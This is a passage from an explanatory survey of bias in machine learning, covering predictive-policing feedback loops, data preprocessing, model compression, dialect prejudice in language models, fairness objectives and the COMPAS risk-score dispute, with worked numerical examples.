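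A small example shows how such a loop works. Two districts, North and South, have the same number of crimes each week. The police have ten patrols, and each discovers five crimes a week in either district. Out of habit, the police start with six patrols in North and four in South, so in the first week they record 30 crimes in North and 20 in South. If a program then assigns patrols each week in proportion to recorded crime, the split stays at six and four. After 100 weeks, the police have recorded 3,000 crimes in North and 2,000 in South, which looks like overwhelming evidence that North has more crime.

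The result is worse if the department chases hotspots. Suppose it moves one patrol each week to the district with more recorded crime.

| Week | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

By the fifth week South appears to have no crime, and no patrol is there to discover otherwise.

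Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Their model is an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

When the districts have equal crime rates, the police would never learn that they are equal. The long-run split of patrols is random, and its probabilities depend only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. Starting with six balls for North and four for South, about two-thirds of runs would settle with North getting between 45% and 75% of patrols.

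When the rates differ even slightly, one district ends up with all the visits. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, and visits start out evenly split. The second district supplies 52.4% of new records, which is its correct share. But once it gets 52.4% of the visits, it supplies 54.8% of the records, because the algorithm counts the higher crime rate again on top of the extra visits. The district's share keeps growing towards 100%.

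Ensign and colleagues ran the model with the Oakland data for the two areas that had the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of police should have gone to the area with more incidents, but the model eventually sent them all there. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers are, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their remedy is to discard records at a rate that matches the patrols. If officers spend 60% of their time in North and 40% in South, the department discards 60% of the crimes they discover in North and 40% of those they discover in South. In the example above, North keeps 12 of its 30 records and South keeps 12 of its 20, which correctly shows equal crime. In simulations, this allowed both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm to approach the right split. The remedy assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate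 wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they don't.

It is less clear how often this happens in real police departments. The Markup (2021), a news organization, notes that Lum and Isaac's study did not use predictions that any police force had received. The study also placed its estimated drug crimes where users live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on those estimates being right, because targeted patrols would make even representative data unrepresentative.

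The only field experiment among these studies found no such effect. Each day, Los Angeles police received a map of target areas drawn up by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two in the ethnic mix of people arrested. But the algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which mostly come from victims. And because the trial compared the algorithm with analysts, it could not show whether both were biased. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if the data shift towards arrests or crimes that police have discretion over. Their result is compatible with the Oakland simulations, which used that kind of data.

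### Changing the data that already exist

A hospital can switch from predicting cost to predicting health because it has records of both. An employer that has only records of its own past hiring decisions may have no better target to predict. It could pay trained assessors to relabel old applications, preferably with names and other signs of sex removed, but that is slow, and many applicants can't be judged fairly from their written applications alone.

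In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2012) offer methods that adjust the existing data before training. They measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. If a company hires 10 of 50 female applicants and 30 of 50 male applicants, the rates are 20% and 60%, so the difference is 40 percentage points.

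One method, called massaging, changes labels. Relabelling 10 rejected women as hired and 10 hired men as rejected would bring the hiring rate for both groups to 40%. A ranking model selects which people to relabel. Because nobody has reassessed the applicants, the new labels don't gain the accuracy that a fresh assessment would provide.

Reweighing keeps every label and changes how much each record counts in training. For group *a* and outcome *y*, the weight is:

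w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. Women are half of the applicants and the company hired 40% of applicants overall, so hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records if sex made no difference. They actually make up 10%, so each hired woman's record gets a weight of 20% / 10% = 2.

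| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Women, not hired | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, not hired | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |

Both weighted hiring rates are now 40%. But the model still learns the traits of successful women from only ten people, and if those ten were unusual, reweighing doubles their influence.

Kamiran and Calders found that massaging, and a form of resampling that concentrates on borderline cases, reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy against unmodified test data, so where past decisions were unfair, some of the loss comes from the model not reproducing them.

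These methods assume that the groups' rates should be equal, so they are the wrong choice for some kinds of bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. If the developers had reweighed the cost data so that Black and White patients were equally likely to count as high-risk, a model that reproduced those rates would have selected a group about 12% Black, compared with 17.7% under the original algorithm. Reweighing would have removed the association between race and cost but left sick Black patients with even less help.

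### Does cleaner data produce a fairer model?

The hospital case suggests that better data can make a model much fairer. The evidence for language models is weaker. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) presents tools that measure how often a text collection mentions each group, filter out explicit stereotypes, and add copies of sentences with the group changed. In tests on gender, religion and age, the tools reduced both representation bias and stereotypes in the text.

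The researchers then fine-tuned several language models on the cleaned text. The models were small by current standards, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they did not consistently do better on tests of bias.

One likely reason is that a language model has already learned associations from a huge amount of other text before anyone fine-tunes it. The hospital models, by contrast, learned their task only from data the researchers had corrected. Görge and colleagues also blame gaps in current evaluation methods, including the failure of many studies to separate the effect of cleaning the text from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Their experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer cleaned all of a model's original training data. But a team that adapts someone else's model can't assume that a cleaner dataset has made the system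 fairer, so it has to test the model directly.

### Why deleting the race or sex column usually fails

The most obvious way to clean a dataset is to delete the column for a sensitive attribute such as race. According to The Markup, PredPol defended its software by saying it used no data on race. The hospital algorithm didn't use race either.

Removing a sensitive column, such as sex, often leaves much of the same information in other columns. Suppose a phrase appears on 30% of women's résumés and 1% of men's. If there are equal numbers of men and women, 97% of the résumés with that phrase belong to women, so a model can penalize women without data on anyone's sex. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. They also tried deleting the columns most closely correlated with the sensitive one, but those columns may contain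 useful information, and in a long résumé almost any word could be a weak proxy for sex.

Deletion also leaves the labels unchanged. A course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints an essay in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss an algorithm for parole decisions. Its developers could remove ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number may reflect years of biased policing. If they removed everything affected by past bias, they might have little data left. The hospital experiments also show that deletion is not enough, since three models that all ignored race selected groups ranging from 14.1% to 26.7% Black.

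Deleting a sensitive column does help when a model would otherwise use it directly. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that can't observe whether an applicant's family would help with repayments and is tempted to use ethnicity as a proxy. Without the ethnicity column, the bank can't use ethnicity directly, though an applicant's address may be a partial substitute.

A team that deletes the column from its data also can no longer compare error rates between groups or calculate Kamiran and Calders's weights. It can avoid this by keeping the column for testing and weighting but leaving it out of the model's inputs.

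## What bias can the algorithm add when the data stay the same?

Algorithmic bias, in the narrow sense, is the disparity between groups that choices about the model add. Two teams can train models on the same records and end up with different gaps between groups because one team picked a simpler type of model, trained it to minimise a different quantity, or shrank the finished model to make it cheaper to run.

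### One cut-off for two groups

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so each group influences the result in proportion to its size. Suppose a hospital wants a model that identifies which patients doctors should treat. The hospital uses a blood test with results from 0 to 100, spread evenly within each of two groups. In group A, which has 950 patients, everyone with a result above 50 has the disease. In group B, which has 50 patients, everyone above 70 has it. The records are complete and every diagnosis is correct.

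| Cut-off | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for everyone | 0 (0%) | 10 (20%) | 10 (1%) |
| 60 for everyone | 95 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 70 for everyone | 190 (20%) | 0 (0%) | 190 (19%) |
| 50 for A, 70 for B | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

If the model can have only one cut-off, training will set it at 50, because each point above that adds 9.5 errors in group A and removes only half an error in group B. At 50, the model is right about 99% of patients, but doctors treat a fifth of group B for a disease those patients don't have. A cut-off of 60 makes the two groups' error rates equal but multiplies total errors by ten.

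The problem is that the model can use only one cut-off for both groups. Ten times as many patients in the same proportions would not help, because the best single cut-off would still be 50. Group B already has enough patients, since 50 evenly spread results can place its own cut-off to within about two points. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias, and the remedy is a model that can treat the groups differently. It could use group membership directly, which may be illegal in lending or hiring, or a measurement that explains why group B's results are higher.

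### What compression does to small groups

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them. Pruning removes the parts of a model that seem to contribute least, and quantization stores its numbers less precisely. Developers commonly accept a compressed model if its overall accuracy has barely changed. Overall accuracy is the same kind of average that made the cut-off of 50 look good.

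Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, were among the first to show that overall accuracy can hide compression's uneven effects on different groups. They trained a model to sort photographs of celebrities by whether the person had blond hair, then compressed it by removing 95% of its parameters. Accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate for men rose by half, from 0.9% to about 1.4%. This was a small absolute change, and men still had a lower rate than the whole set of photographs (about 3.1% after compression). So the experiment is better evidence that compression affects groups unevenly than that it does serious harm.

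A likely reason is that parameters which matter only for rare examples do little for average accuracy. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) tested this idea across several models, datasets and pruning methods. As pruning increased, performance fell most on categories that were rare in the data or hard to learn. The effect depends on how much developers remove, though. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh removed between 80% and 99.5% of the parameters from image models and found disparities for particular groups mainly near the top of that range.

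The most detailed test so far concerns speech recognition. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) connected two existing models, Whisper, which converts sound into numbers, and the language model Qwen2.5, which turns those numbers into text. They trained only the small component connecting them. They then removed two of Whisper's 32 layers at a time, starting from the top, and retrained the component after each cut. They never used demographic labels in training and chose between versions only by overall word error rate, as an ordinary developer would.

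They then tested each version on 26,417 recordings from Fair-Speech, a dataset whose speakers reported their own backgrounds. The table shows word error rates for three of the seven ethnic groups and for all speakers combined.

| Layers removed | Asian speakers | White speakers | Black speakers | All speakers | Gap between Black and Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7% | 20.6% | 27.2% | 21.6% | 13.5 points |
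| 2 | 13.1% | 20.1% | 28.1% | 21.1% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 16.3% | 22.7% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 18.0 points |
| 6 | 22.2% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 32.0% | 20.6 points |
| 8 | 26.5% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 37.6% | 24.5 points |

Removing two layers makes the system smaller and lowers the overall error rate by half a point, but it raises the rate for Black speakers by 0.9 points. Black speakers already had the worst results, and they are the only group with a statistically significant increase.

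After eight layers, the system gets about half of Black speakers' words wrong. The gap between Black and Asian speakers has nearly doubled in percentage points, but Black speakers' error rate has grown slightly less in proportion, to 1.87 times its starting value, compared with 1.93 times for Asian speakers. White speakers' rate rose to only 1.54 times its starting value, so Black speakers fell further behind them on both measures. Kolluri and colleagues give most weight to the error rate of the worst-served group. That makes sense for a product people have to use, because a transcript with a quarter of its words wrong may be worth correcting, but one with half of them wrong probably isn't.

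The evidence is also weakest for the first cut. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, from a single random starting point, and their significance tests account for chance in the choice of recordings but not in training. The changes of 0.5 and 0.9 points could therefore be partly luck. The steady widening over the next three cuts is harder to explain by luck.

The hidden damage appeared in only some of the tests. Removing two layers from each of two smaller versions of Whisper raised the overall error rate by 10.8 and 2.3 points, which developers would have noticed. On another dataset, Common Voice, the error-rate gap between speakers with Indian or South Asian accents and those with US accents grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, but the ratio between their error rates stayed near 1.4 and overall performance worsened from the start.

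Kolluri and colleagues also tried to repair the pruned systems with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. It reduced the overall error rate at every depth; with no layers removed, the rate fell from 21.6% to 17.7%. But it helped Asian speakers more than Black speakers, so the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' rose from 1.99 to 2.20. More training to minimise average error tends to favour the same groups as before.

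Averages can hide changes in language models too. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compressed models and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The overall bias score hardly changed, but in one 13-billion-parameter model, a common form of quantization raised the score for age by 9.4 and lowered the score for race combined with gender by 1.2. The researchers found no pattern that would let a developer predict which groups a compression method will affect.

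### Dialect prejudice in language models

Pre-training a language model mostly means teaching it to predict text from the web. In post-training, developers then teach the model to answer questions helpfully and avoid offensive replies, partly by using people's ratings of its answers. Post-training adds some data of its own, but comparing two versions of a model with the same pre-training text shows what post-training changes.

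*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether post-training removes racial prejudice. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. In African American English, a tweet might begin "I be so happy when I wake up", and in Standard American English, "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers asked 12 models what the writer was like and never mentioned race.

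The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

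When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words each model openly associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the words associated with the dialect was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Post-training had removed the prejudice that people normally test for, but not the prejudice against the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues note that the datasets of human ratings contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

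Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones behave much the same way. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in early 2026. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 models were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by 77 percentage points on average. They were also less likely to call its writer educated (69 points) or hireable (31 points).

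In a separate experiment, Törnberg kept the dialect the same and changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly *more* hireable than people with typically White names, by 3 points on average. One explanation is that developers have corrected the kind of discrimination that auditors can easily check for. An employer who tested a hiring tool only by swapping names would conclude that it was fair to Black applicants, or even favoured them.

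The 77-point dialect gap in professionalism may be larger than everyday writing would produce, because Törnberg's texts put many features of the dialect into a few sentences and judging whether a text is "professional" partly means judging its formality. The gap in hireability is harder to dismiss, since the content was identical.

A model can show more bias when it compares people than when it rates them one at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The ratings favoured Standard American English when the models saw one tweet at a time, and favoured it more when they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger in the side-by-side comparison. A recruiter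 who asks a model to rank applicants is also asking it to compare people.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' result. But Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. Post-training could easily have taught models to be careful when a prompt names the group but not when it names the dialect.

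Models also perform worse in African American English, apart from any stereotypes about its speakers. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English, and every family of models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all tended to switch to Standard American English when asked to continue a text written in the dialect.

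Most of these studies reuse the same 2,019 tweets and their Standard American English translations, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of studies using different texts would. Törnberg's results are valuable partly because they use other texts.

### Does post-training make it worse?

Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback left dialect prejudice roughly unchanged. A later experiment suggests that post-training can strengthen some hidden associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B from before and after post-training. When asked whether it agreed with negative statements about "black" and "white", the earlier version gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the later one 8.1%. When asked only to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the earlier version linked "black"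 with the negative word 64.1% of the time and the later one 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

Sun and colleagues looked inside smaller versions of the model for an explanation. After post-training, the model tended to process "black" in these word lists as a colour. They think this is why it failed to trigger the safeguards it had learned for questions about race. When they altered its internal state so that it processed the words as races, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

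That account also limits what the experiment shows. If the model is treating the words as colours, some of the 91.4% may reflect ordinary negative uses of the word "black" and have little to do with people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the post-trained model's figure was 38.5%, which is below neutral.

Post-training often uses a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will like. Its biases can pass into the language model it helps to train. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models and found that they predicted human preferences about 4 percentage points less accurately when software had translated the texts into African American English. All 17 gave the translated texts lower scores. This pattern disappeared with texts that people had written. Six models scored Standard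 American English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore reflect lower scores for awkward machine translation. Yang's results for ten other reward models were just as mixed, with preferences that varied by type of problem.

Researchers can see which step of post-training changes a bias if the developer publishes the model at each step, as the Allen Institute for AI does with OLMo. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) used these versions to rate job applicants. Age bias worsened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and hardly changed in the later steps. Supervised fine-tuning also did the most to make the ratings depend on applicants' qualifications, so a developer couldn't simply skip it. These results cover only one model and one kind of bias.

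Letting a model reason before it answers can also change its bias without changing the data. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reasoning greatly reduced hidden stereotypes in GPT and Claude models but made little difference in Gemini and Llama models.

### Is bias "only a data problem"?

In June 2020, a tool that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a White man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He added that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was his most prominent opponent in the argument that followed. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) describes LeCun's position as popular among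 AI researchers.

The best argument that bias comes from the data is that a learning algorithm starts with no information about any group. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed language models through more than 780 saved stages of training. An untrained model had no stereotypes. They appeared early, within the first 7% of pre-training for one OLMo model, at about the time it was learning to predict text well. The models also tended to favour a stereotype more strongly if its words occurred together more often in the training text. Post-training changed little. On this evidence, stereotypes are among the word patterns a model picks up when it learns a language, and removing them means changing the training text.

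Differences in what the two teams measured may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large effect Sun and colleagues found from post-training. Yahia and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence, and examined the internals of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues measured how a much larger model answers instructions. Post-training may change the answers a good deal while leaving the underlying associations mostly unchanged.

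The best argument against LeCun is that disparities can change while the data stay fixed. In the blood test example, the disparity falls from 20 percentage points to zero when the model gets a second cut-off. In the speech experiments, it grows when developers remove layers. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The overall score on one stereotype test varied by 3.9 percentage points between copies, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. The physical appearance section is short, so a few changed answers move its score a lot, but none of the variation can come from the choice of data.

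LeCun's own example supports both sides. Training on Senegalese faces would stop the tool from turning Obama White, but by his account it would then make White people look African. The data determine whose faces the tool gets wrong, but it is likely to get some wrong because its method fills in missing detail with whatever was common in training.

Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* gives two more examples of design choices that matter to small groups. One is how long to train, because models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. The other is differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. It protects people with unusual records by making the model learn less from those records, which can also make the model less accurate for them.

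Hooker's practical objection is even stronger. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises it, developers can repair the data only if they know in advance which attributes will cause harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. They rarely have either. For instance, few collections of web text record each document's dialect, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts African American English at 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

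Changing the data can also have unintended effects. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on two tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the documents a filter rated highest raised the stereotype score for one collection by 3.7 points and lowered it for another by 1.9.

Stinson describes a case in which the data had no errors to fix. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. They hadn't hired enough teachers, so pupils at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of those whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. A defender of LeCun could argue that this is deployment bias, since alphabetical order is harmless and the boards used it badly. Stinson answers that an algorithm is a set of rules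 for a particular task, so the same rule can be fair for arranging conference queues but unfair for deciding which pupils get teachers first.

Bias is therefore not only a data problem, although for language models the data may well be the largest part of it. A team that thinks only the data matter will keep collecting more when a different model or objective would have helped. Blaming only the algorithm is just as serious a mistake. Amazon, for example, could have replaced the algorithm in its résumé scorer and still had the bias that came from the training data.

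### Changing what training minimises

Developers can also change the objective to reduce a disparity. For the two groups of patients, ordinary training minimises

0.95 × L(A) + 0.05 × L(B)

where L(A) and L(B) are the average losses in each group. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Worst-group optimisation, which researchers call group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the larger of the two instead:

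max(L(A), L(B))

If the loss is the error rate, a single cut-off of 50 gives a maximum group error rate of 20% and a cut-off of 60 gives 10%, so training now produces a cut-off of 60. Group B counts as much as group A, although it is one-nineteenth the size. With more than two groups, the maximum is taken over all of them.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) reports that training to minimise the worst-performing group's loss often fails in large neural networks without strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Without it, a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, bringing every group's training loss close to zero. Training then has almost no loss left to reduce, even if the network still does badly on new examples from the smaller group.

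Worst-group optimisation has two other weaknesses. It requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that it can go wrong if one group's labels contain many more mistakes than another's. That group will have the highest loss whatever the model does, so training concentrates on fitting the mistakes.

A simpler alternative is to balance the data, by giving small groups more weight or discarding examples from large ones until all groups are the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared the approaches on standard image and text benchmarks in 2022 and found simple balancing competitive with more complicated methods. Balancing is sensible to try first, but it can't do everything that worst-group optimisation does. If groups A and B have equal weight, every cut-off from 50 to 70 gives the same average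 error of 10%, including the two that put all the errors on one group.

Fairness constraints keep the ordinary objective but add a limit, such as a maximum difference between the groups' error rates. If the hospital allows a difference of 10 percentage points, the best single cut-off is 55, with error rates of 5% and 15% and about 55 errors. If it allows no difference, the best cut-off is 60, with 100 errors. The constraint lets developers choose how much overall accuracy to give up, but someone has to decide which error rates to equalise.

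In adversarial training, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output or internal calculations, and training penalises the first model whenever the guess is right. Over time, the first model should stop using information about the group. This suits cases where the group doesn't affect the right answer, such as maths problems written in different dialects. Yang could identify a problem's dialect from the internal calculations of nine language models with at least 99% accuracy, so there is plenty of information to remove. But in the hospital, group B needs a different cut-off, which a model can't provide unless it can distinguish the groups. Sun and colleagues' experiment also suggests that removing group information can be the wrong remedy, since making the model more aware of race reduced its bias.

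Developers can also train a model directly on the behaviour they want. Kondapally and colleagues took pairs of tweets, each with one version in African American English, and trained a small Llama model to give that version the rating it had already given the other. When the model rated one tweet at a time, the gap between the two versions' ratings shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, including intelligence. When it compared tweets side by side, the results were inconsistent.

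### Equality by making some people worse off

A fairness method can close the gap between two groups by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the better-served one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the second outcome levelling down and object that many fairness methods allow it because they measure only the gap.

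Suppose a screening system finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, and the developers can't raise the lower figure. Ordinary training would keep the first group's rate at 90%. A constraint that requires equal rates would lower that rate to 70%, so the system would miss more cancers in the first group without finding any more in the second. Worst-group optimisation doesn't require this reduction, but it doesn't prevent it either, because its objective measures only the worst group's result, which is 70% either way.

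Levelling down can also happen by accident. In Kolluri and colleagues' speech experiments, the gap between age groups narrowed as they removed layers, because the oldest speakers, who had the worst results at the start, lost accuracy more slowly than everyone else. A developer who tracked only the gap would have recorded an improvement while the system got worse for all ages, so developers need to compare each group's error rate with its earlier rate.

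Moving the hospital's cut-off from 50 to 60 is harder to judge, because it does benefit group B. Five fewer of its patients receive treatment they don't need, but 95 patients in group A who have the disease go untreated. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the treatment and the disease are. The error rates, now equal at 10%, don't measure those harms.

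## Why can a criminal risk score be accurate and still treat groups unequally?

In 2016, a newsroom and the company that sold the scoring software studied the same defendants' risk scores in one Florida county. The newsroom concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants, and the company concluded that they weren't. They disagreed because they had measured different things, not because either had made a big mistake in the arithmetic. Researchers soon proved that no realistic score could have satisfied both measures.

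The software is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called Equivant, made it. Most defendants who enter the Broward County jail answer a questionnaire, and COMPAS uses the answers to score their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

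### Two readings of one table

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, excluding traffic tickets and missed hearings. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's manual, supervision agencies took more interest in people with those scores. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, most of them Black or White.

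| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, White defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have a low score. The newsroom based its case mainly on these two gaps.

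Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company relied on predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive value in each group. Black defendants with a medium or high score had a 63% chance of a new arrest, compared with 59% for White defendants, so a judge could read the score in much the same way for both. If anything, the score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. COMPAS was also right about similar shares of each group, 64% of Black defendants and 67% of White defendants.

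Northpointe objected that medium scores should not count as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the disparity is starker with high scores alone, which went to 16% of Black defendants with no new arrest and 5% of White defendants with no new arrest. The ratio between the two rates does rise, from about two to about three, but the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11.

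Northpointe also complained that the newsroom had ignored the difference in base rates. But the reporters had run a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history, current charge and later arrests, and found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. The regression used only three age bands, however, so a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old counted as the same age. Age was the strongest predictor of a higher score, and Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger, so age may explain some of the 45%.

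ProPublica also replied, wrongly, that a White defendant with a medium or high score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It inferred this from the finding that such a score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for White defendants and by only 1.61 for Black defendants. But the odds for Black defendants were higher to begin with. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of Black defendants with these scores reoffended, compared with 59% of White defendants.

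Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error that both sides had missed. ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off to people with no new arrest but not to reoffenders, so it kept too many reoffenders. This inflates the base rates and the positive predictive values. It doesn't affect the false positive rates, which count only people with no new arrest, so the disparity in those rates, which is at the centre of the dispute, remains.

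### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that predictive parity itself produces unequal error rates when base rates differ. The proof takes three steps. In a group of N people with base rate p, the score correctly flags everyone who will have a new arrest except the share it misses:

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

where FNR is the false negative rate. Positive predictive value (PPV) determines how many wrong flags come with those correct ones. If PPV is 60%, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. In general:

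false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) divides this number by the N × (1 − p) people who will have no new arrest. N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both of two groups, each with 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
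| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (40 for every 60 correct) | 200 | 120 |
| People who will have no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The score flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both. Yet a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The first group has more correct flags and, because the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, more wrong ones too. It also has fewer people who would not reoffend, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

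Chouldechova found that COMPAS came close to predictive parity in Broward County when "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above any higher cutoff, but its error rates for Black and White defendants differed at every cutoff. The gap in false positive rates remained among defendants with few earlier offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants, while keeping predictive parity, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

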